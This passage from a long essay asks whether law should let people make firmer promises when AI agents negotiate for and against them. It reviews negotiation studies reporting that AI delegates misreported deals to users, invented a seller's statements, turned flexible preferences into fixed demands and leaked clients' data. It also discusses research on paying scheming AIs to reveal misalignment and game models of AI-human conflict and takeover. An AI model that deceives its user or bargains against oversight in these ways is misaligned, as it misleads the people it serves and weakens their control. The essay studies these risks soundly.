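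| Guarantees by relatives | Let the relative go bankrupt too | Undue influence, warnings to guarantors |
| Exclusion from services | Very little | Competition, unfair-terms law |
| Persuasion to keep performing | Let her stop at any time | Cooling-off rights, the EU's ban on manipulative AI |

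## Would equally skilled AI delegates make the protections unnecessary?

People can send their own AI delegates to negotiate with a firm's AI agent. Suppose the firm's agent can take 60% of the surplus from the woman with the $450,000 offer, as GPT-5 did from business students. She loses $10,000 by bargaining against it herself, and an equally skilled delegate would prevent that loss. If people need protection only because they bargain badly, then once she has such a delegate, the law would be stopping her from making a deal that she and a competent adviser both thought worthwhile.

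This argument assumes that ordinary people will have delegates as good as the firm's, which may become true but is not yet. It also wrongly assumes that bad bargaining is the only danger.

### Better and worse agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when some people have better delegates than others. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let Claude agents trade their belongings. Each agent had $100 to spend and instructions from a short interview with its owner. The agents haggled on Slack, and nobody could step in. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and employees exchanged the goods from its 186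 deals, which were worth just over $4,000.

For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The average price was about $20, so a weaker agent cost its owner roughly an eighth of the price. In one case, the same buyer paid $38 for a broken bicycle when Haiku sold it and $65 for the same bicycle when Opus did. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference, so it did not make up for a weaker model.

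The owners of weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, people gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. When asked to compare their results from all four markets, 17 of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other preferred Opus's results, and 11 preferred Haiku's. That split could easily be chance, and the experiment was too small to rule out that some people did notice. But a customer in a real market sees only one result, which makes a bad deal even harder to spot.

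In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents haggle over electronics, vehicles and real estate. They compared each pairing of agents with deals in which a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, acted for both sides. Buyers with weaker agents paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers with weaker agents took in 7% to 14% less. These are percentages of the sale price, so the percentage loss in a seller's profit would be larger. The woman in the example is selling her labour, so she is on the side that lost more by having a weak agent.

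Developers have since replaced these models, but newer ones still get unequal results in tests. In *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025), pairs of models divided 100 units over several rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept about 83 on average when it made the first proposal to GPT-4.1 mini. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the buyer took 52% of the surplus when GPT-5.2 was buying from the smaller GPT-5-mini, but 35% when GPT-5.2 was the seller.

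Giving the woman the same model as the firm would not guarantee her an even split. When models in that study bargained with copies of themselves over a supply contract, the buyer's average share was 38% for GPT-5.2, 54% for Gemini 3 Pro and 91% for Qwen3-Max. If her negotiation went the same way, she would get about $462,000 if both sides used GPT-5.2 and about $409,000 if both used Qwen3-Max. The firm could also test which models and instructions work best in its role, whereas she may negotiate only one such contract in her life.

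### People who want the final say

A good delegate helps only if people let it negotiate. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each person played three games, each with a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash: an advisor that suggested moves, a coach that commented on moves the player had drafted, and a delegate that made the moves itself. Players could also ignore the AI. When asked which they would want in future games, 44% chose the advisor, 21% chose no AI, and only 19% chose the delegate.

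Yet groups with delegates did best. Their total surplus exceeded that of groups without AI by about 8% of the largest possible surplus, while advisors and coaches made almost no difference. The evidence for delegates is only suggestive, because their advantage was no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing three kinds of help. Players who asked the advisor for a proposal changed it 29% of the time, more often to shrink the trade than to enlarge it. About 70% of those who consulted the coach kept their original offer. The AI took about 10 seconds of a 60-second turn to reply, so some players may have ignored it for lack of time.

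Someone selling ten years of her own work is sensible to want the final say. But if she has it, the firm's agent can try to persuade her directly when it can't out-argue her delegate, and persuasion is AI's clearest advantage over people.

Staying involved in a negotiation doesn't always lower a user's earnings. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. Agents that could consult a user earned 13.7% more on average than agents with only written instructions. However, GPT-5.6 played the users, and it doesn't get tired or nervous as a person might.

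### Loyalty and authority

A skilled delegate can still serve its user badly. Pan and colleagues found that the agent misreported the negotiation to its user in 13% of the games with a user. One agent pressed its user to accept a price by saying that the seller would not go lower, which the seller had never said. The rate of misconduct towards users ranged from 1.6% of games for one version of GPT-5.6 to 16% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 50% for the older Claude Haiku 4.5.

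In 17% of the games, the agent presented a flexible preference to the other side as a fixed demand, compared with 3% when there was no user. One user had described a price as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent called it non-negotiable. Such an agent makes a commitment that its user never chose. This hardly affected the payoffs in these tests, but if both sides' delegates did it and stuck to it, the users could lose a deal they both wanted.

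The law requires human agents to be loyal, stay within their authority and keep their clients' secrets. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) turned these duties into automatic checks and applied them to 17 models that anyone can download. The models negotiated refunds, medical bills, rent deposits and similar matters. They breached at least one duty in 48% of the agreements they reached, with rates from 18% for the best model to 96% for the worst. Even the best model told an internet provider that its client would settle for $145 or more, and got exactly $145. Another gave a client's passport number and home address to a fake compliance check.

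These figures probably overstate the danger from today's leading commercial models, which Liu didn't test. The scripted opponent also exploited every leak, which few AI bargainers do reliably. But a simple rule-based program handled 92% of the cases correctly, compared with 75% for the best model, so most of the failures were avoidable. Exceeding authority may be the easiest failure to fix. Liu tried a software check on binding steps in one model, and it stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements but did nothing to stop leaks.

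Commercial models also reveal their users' private information. According to *Loyal Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget and lease limits while negotiating a rental. How much this harms the user depends on the other side. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a supplier's agent that knew a purchaser's maximum price used it to steer the negotiation in its own favour. However, Cosentino and colleagues repeated their test with another model and again found that telling the seller about the buyer's priorities helped the buyer more. A spending limit is probably more useful to an opponent than a list of priorities.

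Making delegates more guarded can also make them refuse reasonable requests from their own users. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested 13 models and found that nine failed their users in at most about a fifth of cases. Three failed in more than half, mostly by refusing such requests. The methods Li and Shi tried for reducing leaks also increased refusals. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that handle disputes for customers, so he has both a commercial interest in the subject and experience with it.

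A delegate's provider may also have interests of its own. Suppose the woman's provider charges 2% of whatever she is paid, so it earns $9,000 from a $450,000 deal. Holding out for $460,000 would earn it another $200 but might lose the deal, so the provider gains on average only if that risk is below about 2%. Before the fee, the woman would gain $60,000 over her outside option instead of $50,000, so holding out is worth it to her at any risk below about 17%. A delegate that served the provider would therefore settle too early, however skilled it was. A flat fee would remove this conflict, but others would remain if the firm paid the provider for introductions, or if one company supplied both sides' agents, as Anthropic did in its experiment.

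### What equal skill leaves unsolved

Even a perfectly loyal delegate has to bargain from its client's position. If the firm could hire someone just as good for $420,000, two equally skilled agents would settle on about $410,000 for the woman. The right to leave matters because it stops her position from getting much worse after she signs.

Suppose she takes the job at $45,000 a year and could earn $40,000 elsewhere. Her contract lets the firm change her duties, and courts will order her back if she leaves. In the third year, the firm announces night shifts that would gain it $6,000 a year but be as bad for her as losing $12,000 a year. She would pay up to $12,000 a year to avoid the shifts, and the firm would drop them for anything above $6,000. The two delegates agree that she will pay $9,000 a year. Both have bargained well, yet she is left with $36,000, less than she could earn elsewhere.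 Under present law, she would quit unless the firm raised her pay by at least $7,000, which is more than the shifts are worth to it.

Her delegate could try to prevent this by asking at the start for a ban on night shifts, or for more money to cover the risk. That would work for problems the delegate could foresee, but over ten years the firm will have many chances to find one the delegate missed.

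A delegate's skill also does little to deter threats. In the earlier blackmail example, the threat cost $40,000 to make. If the woman could pledge her future earnings, a skilled delegate might negotiate the blackmailer's demand down from $100,000 to $50,000. He would still gain $10,000, so he would make the threat. A ban on such pledges would have deterred him. A delegate authorized to pledge her earnings could also make her easier to extort, because it could sign at any hour.

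The signalling and market-wide arguments don't depend on anyone making a mistake. A good delegate would tell a safe borrower to sign a harsh bond, because otherwise lenders would assume she was risky. It would also tell each of 1,000 workers to sign a contract that gained him 10, although each would lose about 20 once all the others had signed. Each client is right to follow this advice, but it leaves the group worse off, and better delegates would only spread it faster.

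### The case for relaxing the rules

Equally skilled AI delegates therefore address only the argument from mistakes, but mistakes have caused much of the harm. Pollock misunderstood the law when he pleaded guilty, and recruits to the Maine lumber camps were often mistaken about where they were going. A competent AI adviser could have corrected these mistakes at almost no cost, even for people who could never afford a lawyer.

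Models have also become better at avoiding plainly bad deals. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the oldest models agreed in 19% of negotiations to a contract that lost money for one side. The rate was 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the best ones. These contracts were much simpler than ten years of employment, and the models had all the figures they needed. But if delegates become as reliable with long contracts, a ban will mostly stop people from signing good ones. In the earlier example, someone gains 20 from a good contract and loses 60 from a bad one, and a firm sends four bad offers for every good one. With a delegate that accepts every good offer and only 1% of the bad ones, she gains about 3.5 per offer on average, which she would lose under a ban.

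Easier comparison of employers could help her even more than better haggling. If her delegate can approach hundreds of employers and find one that pays $430,000 over ten years instead of $400,000, an even split with the original firm gives her $465,000 instead of $450,000. Competition also means she loses more from the ban, because she would receive more of the gain from a firmer promise. Good delegates could therefore make binding contracts both less dangerous and more valuable to the people who sign them.

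Delegates might also reduce the harm that contracts do to other people. Those acting for the 1,000 workers could agree that nobody will sign, so that each worker gives up 10 and avoids a loss of about 20. British trade unionists campaigned for more than a decade to end the criminal penalties for leaving a job, but software could poll a workforce in an afternoon. A worker who broke the agreement while the others kept it would gain 10, so the penalty would have to exceed 10. Ordinary damages would be enough, so the workers would not have to bind themselves more firmly than the law now allows. Competition law might block such agreements, particularly among borrowers and self-employed people, because agreeing not to accept certain terms can look like price-fixing. Employers' agents could also coordinate just as quickly to keep wages down.

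### Evidence that would justify relying on delegates

A fair test of skill would repeat Anthropic's market with delegates that ordinary people can afford against agents that firms have trained for profit. The delegates would count as equally skilled only if the price gap were close to zero for both buyers and sellers. Researchers would also need to let the firms' agents speak directly to users, because a delegate gives little protection if the other side can persuade the user to overrule it.

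Loyalty needs a separate standard. Liu's checks are a good start, but someone would have to apply them to leading commercial models and to human agents to set a reasonable benchmark. The AI delegates would also have to pass when their provider stood to earn a commission from the other side.

Negotiations that end within ten turns can't show whether a delegate is good at judging a ten-year contract. To measure that, researchers would have to follow people for years after they signed shorter contracts that the law already allows, and ask how many would sign again.

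Evidence on threats and on harm to other people would have to come from elsewhere. An experiment could give everyone an excellent delegate, let only some of them pledge earnings from later rounds, and count how often other players threatened each group. Economists could also check whether, in places where many workers had accepted long contracts, pay had fallen for those who hadn't. If people who could pledge their earnings received more threats, or workers who refused long contracts lost pay, better delegates would not be enough reason to relax the rules.

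## What do people lose if AI partners cannot rely on their promises?

Suppose a man has a rare disease, and a firm's AI system could design a treatment for him alone at a cost of $300,000. He has no savings, but he earns a good salary and would gladly pay $40,000 a year for ten years. If the firm could count on the full $400,000, it would treat him. But once he was well, a bankruptcy court could release him from the debt. If the firm expects one in three such patients to go bankrupt before paying anything, it expects to collect an average of about $267,000 per patient, which is less than the treatment costs, so it turns him away.

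People lose the most from legal limits on self-binding when the other side has to spend a lot up front, and better AI could create many more deals of that kind in medicine and training. Schelling considered the right to be sued a privilege because of deals like these. American borrowers already pay more for credit because bankruptcy can discharge their debts.

People could lose more if AI systems come to act on their own behalf. Systems that cannot trust people might have a reason to fight them, or might trade only with other AI systems.

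### A prisoner's dilemma between people and AI

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that enforceable promises between people and AI could help prevent a catastrophe. They consider future systems that are roughly as capable as people and misaligned, meaning they pursue goals people do not want. Under current law, such a system would be its developer's property. The developer could delete it or retrain it to pursue other goals, and the courts and police would side with the developer. The AI would therefore have a reason to disable people before they disabled it, and people who foresaw this would have a reason to strike first.

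Their model has two players, people and AI, and each can attack the other or ignore it. An attack aims to disempower the other side for good. The table gives the AI's payoff first:

| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Either way, the AI does better by attacking, and the same is true for people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have gotten 3,000 if both had ignored each other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

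People could promise to treat AI systems well, for example by passing a law against deleting them. In the model, people would then put the AI to work for their own ends, leaving it with 1,500 and themselves with 3,500. The AI would obey because rebelling would earn it only 1,000. But this peace depends on the exact numbers. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give the AI more than 1,000 for it to obey, and keep more than 3,000 themselves to prefer this arrangement to ignoring the AI. They could not do both, because the two shares would add up to more than 3,999.

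The promise of good treatment also lacks credibility. Treating the AI well requires people to give something up, so they will be tempted to stop later. If the AI is growing more powerful, they may also prefer to attack while they can still win. A contract not to attack would be no more credible, since a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, sue for harm done to them and make ordinary contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, for instance. Without a court, each side would rather take what it was promised and give nothing back. If either side can sue for damages, both do better by keeping the bargain, and each gets a payoff of 3 from every exchange. After 1,667 exchanges, each has more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking, which would have ended the trade.

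This calculation counts a distant exchange as much as an immediate one. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean more exchanges were needed, but that is true only up to a point. If each exchange is worth δ times as much as the one before, all future trade together is worth

3 / (1 − δ),

which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, the two sides could discount the future by about 20% a year and still prefer to trade. With one exchange a month, they could discount it by less than 1%. Larger or growing gains from trade would make the condition easier to meet.

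Trust matters even when trade is worth more than an attack, because each side still does better by attacking if it expects to be attacked. Let *V* be the value of continued trade and *q* the AI's confidence that people will keep trading. The AI then prefers trade when

*q* > 1,000 / (*V* − 4,000).

The AI needs only a one-in-six chance that people will cooperate if trade is worth 10,000, but it has to be about 91% sure if trade is worth 5,100. People's credibility therefore matters most when peace is only slightly more profitable than war. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, while people could still exploit AI systems, because giving up that profit would show that people were serious.

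The weak bargainers in their article are children, who can cancel most of their contracts, and today's AI systems, which sometimes agree to foolish ones. The article does not cover what would happen if AI systems out-bargained adults. In its model, each side has 1 without trade and 3 with it, so an exchange creates a total gain of 4. If the AI took 95% of that gain, people would end up with 1.2 and the AI with 4.8. The AI would then need 1,042 exchanges to match the value of an attack, while people would need 4,167. Bad bargaining by people would give the AI more reason to keep the peace and people less. The argument can still hold when people bargain very badly, provided they do not conclude that they would gain more by attacking.

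### Deals with AI systems that may be misaligned

Giving AI systems legal rights would take legislation, so some researchers have looked for deals that could work without it. *Making deals with early schemers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is about schemers, which are AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals while appearing to cooperate. An "early" schemer has at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, and more capable systems will soon replace it. It may therefore accept payment to reveal that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research and report any security holes it knows about.

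An AI cannot own the payment, so the developer would donate it to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. Redwood Research considers human credibility the main obstacle. An AI that sees only a one-in-five chance of being paid needs an offer five times as large as one it fully trusts, but an implausibly large offer may make it trust the developer even less. Negotiating is also riskier for the AI than for people, because they can remember what it reveals while it normally forgets the conversation.

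One reader's comment on *Making deals with early schemers* argued that AI systems with limited wants could be bought off with a very small share of all future resources. If so, the developer could easily afford the payment, and the difficulty would be convincing the AI that the payment would arrive.

*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) suggests that an AI developer sign contracts with people the AI trusts, and lists 16 candidates. Each person would agree to recommend publicly that AI systems work for the developer. In return, the developer would agree to pay them if the AI behaved safely and would spend the money acceptably. Each person would separately promise the AI to spend the payment as it asked. Courts would enforce the developer's promise to pay, but not the person's promise to the AI. Nardo later wrote that the credibility would come mostly from particular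 people's habit of keeping promises, and less from legal or cryptographic mechanisms.

An AI might also doubt that any such contract existed, because its developer controls most of what it sees and researchers routinely test AI systems in invented situations. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* suggests three policies to deal with this. The developer would never deceive an AI about deals. It would tell the AI only the truth whenever it used a special phrase, and it would block outsiders from using that phrase. It would also compensate AI systems for any harm they suffered by helping people, especially if it had misled them.

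Developers' record so far is mixed. When a researcher offered Claude a deal to reveal its misalignment, the main commitments were kept, but the instructions contained false statements about how Anthropic trains its models. In an earlier experiment, researchers put a model in a similar position and did nothing for it when it confessed.

None of these policies would buy off an AI that expected to win a conflict. No company could give it 80% of all future resources in exchange for forgoing an 80% chance of taking over the world. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours simpler deals that the parties can complete and check in the near future, which would leave people with fewer long-term promises to keep.

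### Bargaining with skilled manipulators

In a reply to Nardo, Stephen Fowler objected that people have almost no chance of bargaining successfully with hostile systems known to excel at manipulation. Fowler also feared that credible promises would invite blackmail, and that researchers would start negotiating on their own. The fear of blackmail is Schelling's argument about extortion, applied to AI developers. Fowler added that the systems that convince people they are owed something might be the best manipulators.

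Another reader, Knight Lee, replied that people who need such deals are already in trouble and are trying to limit the damage. Lee wanted the promises to affect mainly what people do in the far future, once the danger has passed, so that an AI could not use them to influence more urgent decisions. But Lee accepted that encouraging researchers to bargain alone could do harm. A third reader compared the deals to a safety valve, saying that an AI with no acceptable alternative may turn to sabotage or escape.

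A better answer is to avoid haggling. A developer could publish a fixed offer that listed the tasks, capped the price and delayed payment until someone had checked the work. The AI could accept or refuse, but it would have little reason to try to persuade employees, because none of them could improve the terms. Redwood Research's compensation policy also needs no negotiation, because the developer would work out afterwards what it owed. Someone would still have to judge whether the AI had kept its side, and the AI could try to manipulate that person. Delaying the judgement until people have better tools would help, but only an AI willing to wait would accept those terms.

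### Agreements made before advanced AI arrives

People may also want to make binding promises to each other about a future that AI will shape. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some of these agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will end up better off.

In Forethought's main example, the United States and China have equal chances of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Forethought assumes that each country values going from 1 unit to 100 as much as going from 100 to 10,000. The gamble is then worth the same to each as a guaranteed 100 units, whereas an equal split would give each 5,000. A deal therefore yields 9,800 units more than the gamble is worth to the two countries combined, but this surplus falls to 879 if one country has a 99% chance of winning. No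 higher authority could enforce the deal, so Forethought suggests that the countries grow at the same pace, use AI systems set to retaliate against cheating, or build a joint enforcer.

The paper also considers deals between individuals. Suppose Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if AI creates enormous wealth and 10 if it doesn't. Bob dislikes risk and Annie doesn't mind it. He promises her 30 of his 100 if the wealth arrives, and she promises him 8 of her 10 if it doesn't. Both prefer this to no deal. But if the wealth would come as a windfall that neither owns yet, Bob can back his promise only with future income, and the law restricts such pledges.

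The restrictions affect the two promises differently. Bob would have to pay only if he had become rich, so he could easily afford it. The discharge would matter mainly if he went bankrupt before the windfall arrived, because it would release him from his promise. Annie would be poor when she had to pay, and she would have to hand over most of what she had. The protections are meant to limit this kind of loss. If she already owns 8 units, she can deposit them with a third party now without any change in the law.

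Forethought itself worries that people would sign such deals unwisely. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Forethought therefore proposes testing whether people understand the deals, letting them cancel badly judged ones, and capping the share of their future resources they could commit, perhaps at 10%.

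### AI systems that trade with each other

AI systems could leave people out of valuable deals without being hostile to them. Two AI agents that can inspect each other's code may be able to trust each other more than either can trust a person. Suppose a deal earns an agent $10,000 if its partner keeps a promise and costs it $100,000 if the partner breaks it. With an AI partner that is 99% reliable, the agent gains $8,900 on average. With a person who is 90% reliable, it loses $1,000 on average, so it refuses the deal, even though nine out of ten such people would have kept their promise.

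Redwood Research's essay on early schemers describes a related choice, in which an early AI can side with people or with a more powerful successor. People have a big advantage because they can agree terms with the early AI before its successor exists. That advantage would shrink once many capable systems were running at the same time and could negotiate directly with each other.

Salib and Goldstein give a reason to think AI systems would still trade with people. They imagine a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 to do it, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to do work that would otherwise use up its chips, even if it could do the work better itself. The argument fails if the AI is short of something people also need, such as energy. It might then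 prefer to take the energy and let people starve.

If the argument holds, people could do much of this work for monthly pay, which requires little trust. They would mainly miss out on deals in which an AI had to spend a lot upfront or rely on someone for years. Even then, other kinds of security could help. If the person in the example put down a $50,000 deposit that the agent could keep if they broke their promise, the deal would be worth $4,000 to the agent on average. Someone without savings would need an employer or insurer to provide the deposit.

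### Who has to be bound

Most of these proposals depend on promises by companies or governments, which have no personal right to quit and no chapter 7 discharge to give up:

| Proposal | Who must be bound | Means | Would weaker personal protections help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract rights for AI systems | Governments, companies and customers | Legislation and ordinary damages | Only with customers who cannot pay |
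| A foundation for early schemers | The developer and the trustees | Donations held in trust | No |
| Contracts with trusted people | The developer and those people | Contract law and reputation | Hardly |
| Honesty and compensation | The developer and its staff | Public commitments and internal rules | No |
| Power-sharing between countries | Governments | Deterrence and joint enforcement | No |
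| Bets on future windfalls | Private individuals | Contracts and deposits | Yes, if they stake future income |

Making it easier to hold workers and debtors to their promises would not make developers' or governments' promises to AIs more credible. A developer can already hand money to trustees or sign a contract that a court will enforce, but the AI cannot sue and may not believe what it sees. Governments' promises are hard to trust because a legislature can repeal the rights it grants.

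In Salib and Goldstein's scheme, some customers would go bankrupt owing money to AI systems. The systems could handle this as lenders do now, by charging a little more or asking for payment in advance. The scheme relies on damages and does not require courts to order anyone to work.

Nardo's trusted people are the private individuals whose promises matter most in the deals with AI systems. One of them might take the developer's money and keep it. Forcing that person to work, or pursuing their wages for life, would be a clumsy remedy. A trust could keep the money separate from the person's own. A lawyer who replied to Nardo suggested using trustees who would lose their own assets if they betrayed either side.

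The man with the rare disease is harder to help. An insurer or a public health service could promise the $400,000 on his behalf and spread the risk over many patients. If neither will, he loses the treatment, and being able to waive his bankruptcy discharge might save his life. But he could then pledge everything he will ever earn, and if no other firm could treat him, the firm would have little reason to ask for only $400,000.

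## Could the law allow firmer promises and keep the protection?

The man with the rare disease needs to promise more than a firm can now count on collecting, but much less than everything he will ever earn. American law already has a few arrangements that fall between banning such self-binding and allowing it without limit, and four tests help compare them. A good arrangement would make a person's promise more credible to an AI-run firm, cap what she could lose by making it, make it hard for a stronger party to pressure her into it, and let her decline without looking like a bad risk.

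### Reaffirming a debt

Bankrupt people who are still paying for a car often reaffirm the loan, which means they still owe it after the discharge. The main safeguards are that the lender must make disclosures, the debtor's lawyer must certify the agreement or a judge must approve it, and the debtor has at least 60 days to back out after it is filed with the court. Under the U.S. Code, a debtor without a lawyer must attend a hearing, where the judge tells her that she doesn't have to reaffirm. Home mortgages do not need the judge's approval.

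If a debtor's income minus her expenses would not cover the payments, the law presumes that the agreement would cause undue hardship. A judge must then review the agreement even if the debtor has a lawyer, although guidance from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin says that no hearing is required when the lender is a credit union.

Moren (2013), in *Debtor's Dilemma*, explains why both sides can gain. Suppose a debtor owes $9,000 on a car that the lender could sell for $5,000. The car is worth $15,000 to her, because she needs it for work and would struggle to get another loan. Both do better if she keeps the car and keeps paying. But she has more to lose if they fail to agree, and the lender can wait, so it can ask for harsh terms. Moren cites Culhane and White (1999), *Debt after discharge*, who found double-digit interest rates in these agreements. One debtor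 reaffirmed a credit card debt at 60%, with no car or other collateral to save.

In the 1990s, about half of all reaffirmations were agreements that lenders obtained directly from debtors and never filed with a court. Some lenders offered new credit in return, and others made deceptive threats of repossession. No court would have enforced these agreements, but debtors did not know that. The retailer Sears paid about $500 million to settle lawsuits over them. Moren infers from the lack of later litigation that the practice has declined.

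Judges stop some bad agreements. A couple in North Carolina wanted to reaffirm a debt of over $20,000 on a car worth $9,000, although the payments would have left them more than $1,000 short each month. They insisted they could manage, but the court refused. Most agreements never get this scrutiny. According to the U.S. Courts' *BAPCPA Table 4*, debtors filed agreements in 215,423 of the 903,290 chapter 7 cases that closed in 2009, and only a tenth of those debtors had no lawyer. The protection therefore depends mostly on whether lawyers are willing to refuse their own clients. These figures don't measure how many debtors were better off a few years later.

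Reaffirmation limits a borrower's loss fairly well, because it keeps only one debt alive. But it does little to make her credible when she most needs to be, which is when she applies for the loan, because she cannot promise a lender in advance that she will reaffirm. The same timing protects her, since no lender can demand a reaffirmation when she applies or treat her as a bad risk for refusing one.

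### Pledging one asset and nothing more

Moren would replace reaffirmation with "ride-through", which lets a debtor keep her car for as long as she pays. If she misses a payment, the lender can take the car but cannot pursue her for any shortfall. In the example, a debtor who lost her car would still owe $4,000 if she had reaffirmed, but nothing under ride-through. Courts in five federal circuits allowed ride-through until Congress changed the law in 2005. Some still allow it when a debtor has tried to reaffirm and a judge has refused, which is how the North Carolina couple kept their car.

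An AI-run lender could rely on such a pledge up to the car's resale value, and the borrower could never lose more than the car and what she had already paid. A lender can still press her to pledge something she badly needs, as finance companies once did with household goods. If she refuses, she may also look as though she expects to default. The main drawback is that the arrangement does not help someone whose only asset is her future earnings.

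### Selling future payments with a judge's approval

The market for structured settlements is the closest American law comes to letting people sell future income. A structured settlement pays an injured person compensation in instalments, often over decades, and some companies buy the instalments for a smaller sum in cash. *Enforcing and Reforming Structured Settlement Protection Acts* (Gordon, 2020) explains that Congress put a 40% tax on any such purchase that a state court had not approved in advance. Forty-nine states have passed laws under which a judge must find that the sale is in the seller's best interest.

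In *Matter of Lincoln & Brennan, LLC v Prudential Assigned Settlement Servs. Corp*, the New York judge Maslow (2026) set out the state's procedure for selling settlement payments. The buyer must give the seller a disclosure statement, including the present value of the payments, at least ten days before she signs. The buyer must also recommend in writing that she get independent advice, though she can decline it in writing. The buyer then files a petition in the county where she lives or where a court approved the settlement, listing her dependants and any earlier sales, and gives the insurer at least 20 days' notice of the hearing. The seller must normally attend. The judge must find that the sale is in her best interest and that the price and fees are fair. The seller cannot waive these protections.

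The seller in Maslow's case was 19 and had recently left foster care. She wanted to sell payments totaling $145,000, due in 2031 and 2036, for $62,823 now. The buyer's disclosure listed their present value as $92,571. She had heard about such sales through unsolicited emails, had declined independent advice, and did not know the name of the company she was selling to. Maslow refused the sale. The price was equivalent to borrowing at about 10% a year, which was not outrageous, and she had used rival offers to raise it from $50,871. She also planned to spend about $24,000 of it on training as a medical assistant. But she was due another $40,000 by June 2027, so she could probably train without giving up the later payments.

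Few judges are so careful. Gordon cites industry estimates that courts approve at least 95% of sales. In 2013, one lawyer filed 594 petitions at a courthouse in Portsmouth, Virginia, where judges once approved 52 in an hour. The Star Tribune, a Minneapolis newspaper, found that Minnesota judges approved 90% of the sales that reached a hearing and appointed a guardian to look after the seller's interests in only one of 1,725 cases. One judge there refused to let a woman under civil commitment for mental illness sell $60,135 of payments for $24,129. The buyer filed a nearly identical deal through an affiliate, and another judge approved it two months later.

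The worst abuses Gordon describes involved Access Funding, a Maryland company. Between 2013 and 2015 it bought $32.6 million of future payments for $7.5 million, about a third of their present value. Most of the deals were with people who had lead poisoning as children, which can impair judgement. Maryland judges approved 119 of the company's 121 petitions involving such people.

Maryland required sellers to get independent advice. In 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, sued Access Funding, alleging that the company steered sellers to a lawyer it paid and told people who had taken cash advances that they had to complete the sale (CFPB, *Access Funding, LLC*). In 2021 the lawyer agreed to pay $50,000 and leave the industry permanently, and the company and two of its leaders agreed to pay another $50,000. The sellers had given up roughly $15 million in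 present value.

Gordon blames the court procedure. The buyer and seller both want approval, so nobody in court has a reason to look for evidence against the sale. Gordon proposes requiring insurers, which usually let sales through for a fee, to object to bad ones, and suggests that states could run auctions. Another remedy already exists in Albuquerque, where judges appoint guardians to investigate almost half of the sales. Sellers there typically keep more of their money than those elsewhere in New Mexico, according to the Star Tribune's *In guardians, victims gain potent advocate*.

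A court-approved sale is fully credible because an insurer makes the payments, so the buyer does not have to trust the seller. Her wages are safe, but she can lose the whole settlement. She loses nothing by declining, though the buyers may keep calling. However, buyers can extract consent too easily. They already search court records for people to approach, and one firm had a database of 122,000 current and prospective customers, according to the Star Tribune's *Relentless tactics target wary sellers*. AI agents could do this work, and write the petitions, for much less money.

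### Binding a company instead of its members

A group of people can also set up a company that makes the promise for them. Suppose an AI-run firm will build a $2 million laboratory only if 20 technicians staff it for five years. The technicians form a company and each puts in $20,000. The company promises to keep all 20 posts filled and hands over the $400,000 as a deposit. If replacing a technician costs $20,000, the deposit covers 20 departures. A technician can quit at any time and lose no more than her $20,000.

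This works well when the firm needs the job filled and doesn't mind who fills it. It wouldn't help the woman who wants $450,000 in advance. If the company passed the money on to her and she left, the company would bear the loss that the firm had refused to risk. The firm could also ask each technician to personally guarantee the company's promise. That would undo much of the protection, although a bankruptcy could still cancel the guarantee. Technicians who stayed out because they lacked $20,000 might look unreliable.

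Bankruptcy law has a much larger example. When asbestos claims overwhelm a company, a court can move them to a trust and forbid claimants to sue the company. Under the U.S. Code, the trust receives securities and a right to future payments from the company. At least 75% of the claimants who vote must agree, and the court appoints someone to represent people who may make claims later. The law can therefore bind a pool of money for decades and release everyone else. But these trusts protect companies from claims by injured people, so a separate entity can also shield the stronger side. For example, an AI-run firm could make its promises through a subsidiary that owns almost nothing.

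### When a little commitment is worse than none

All these arrangements would give people somewhat more power to commit. Two models give different results on whether this is harmless when nobody has to use that power.

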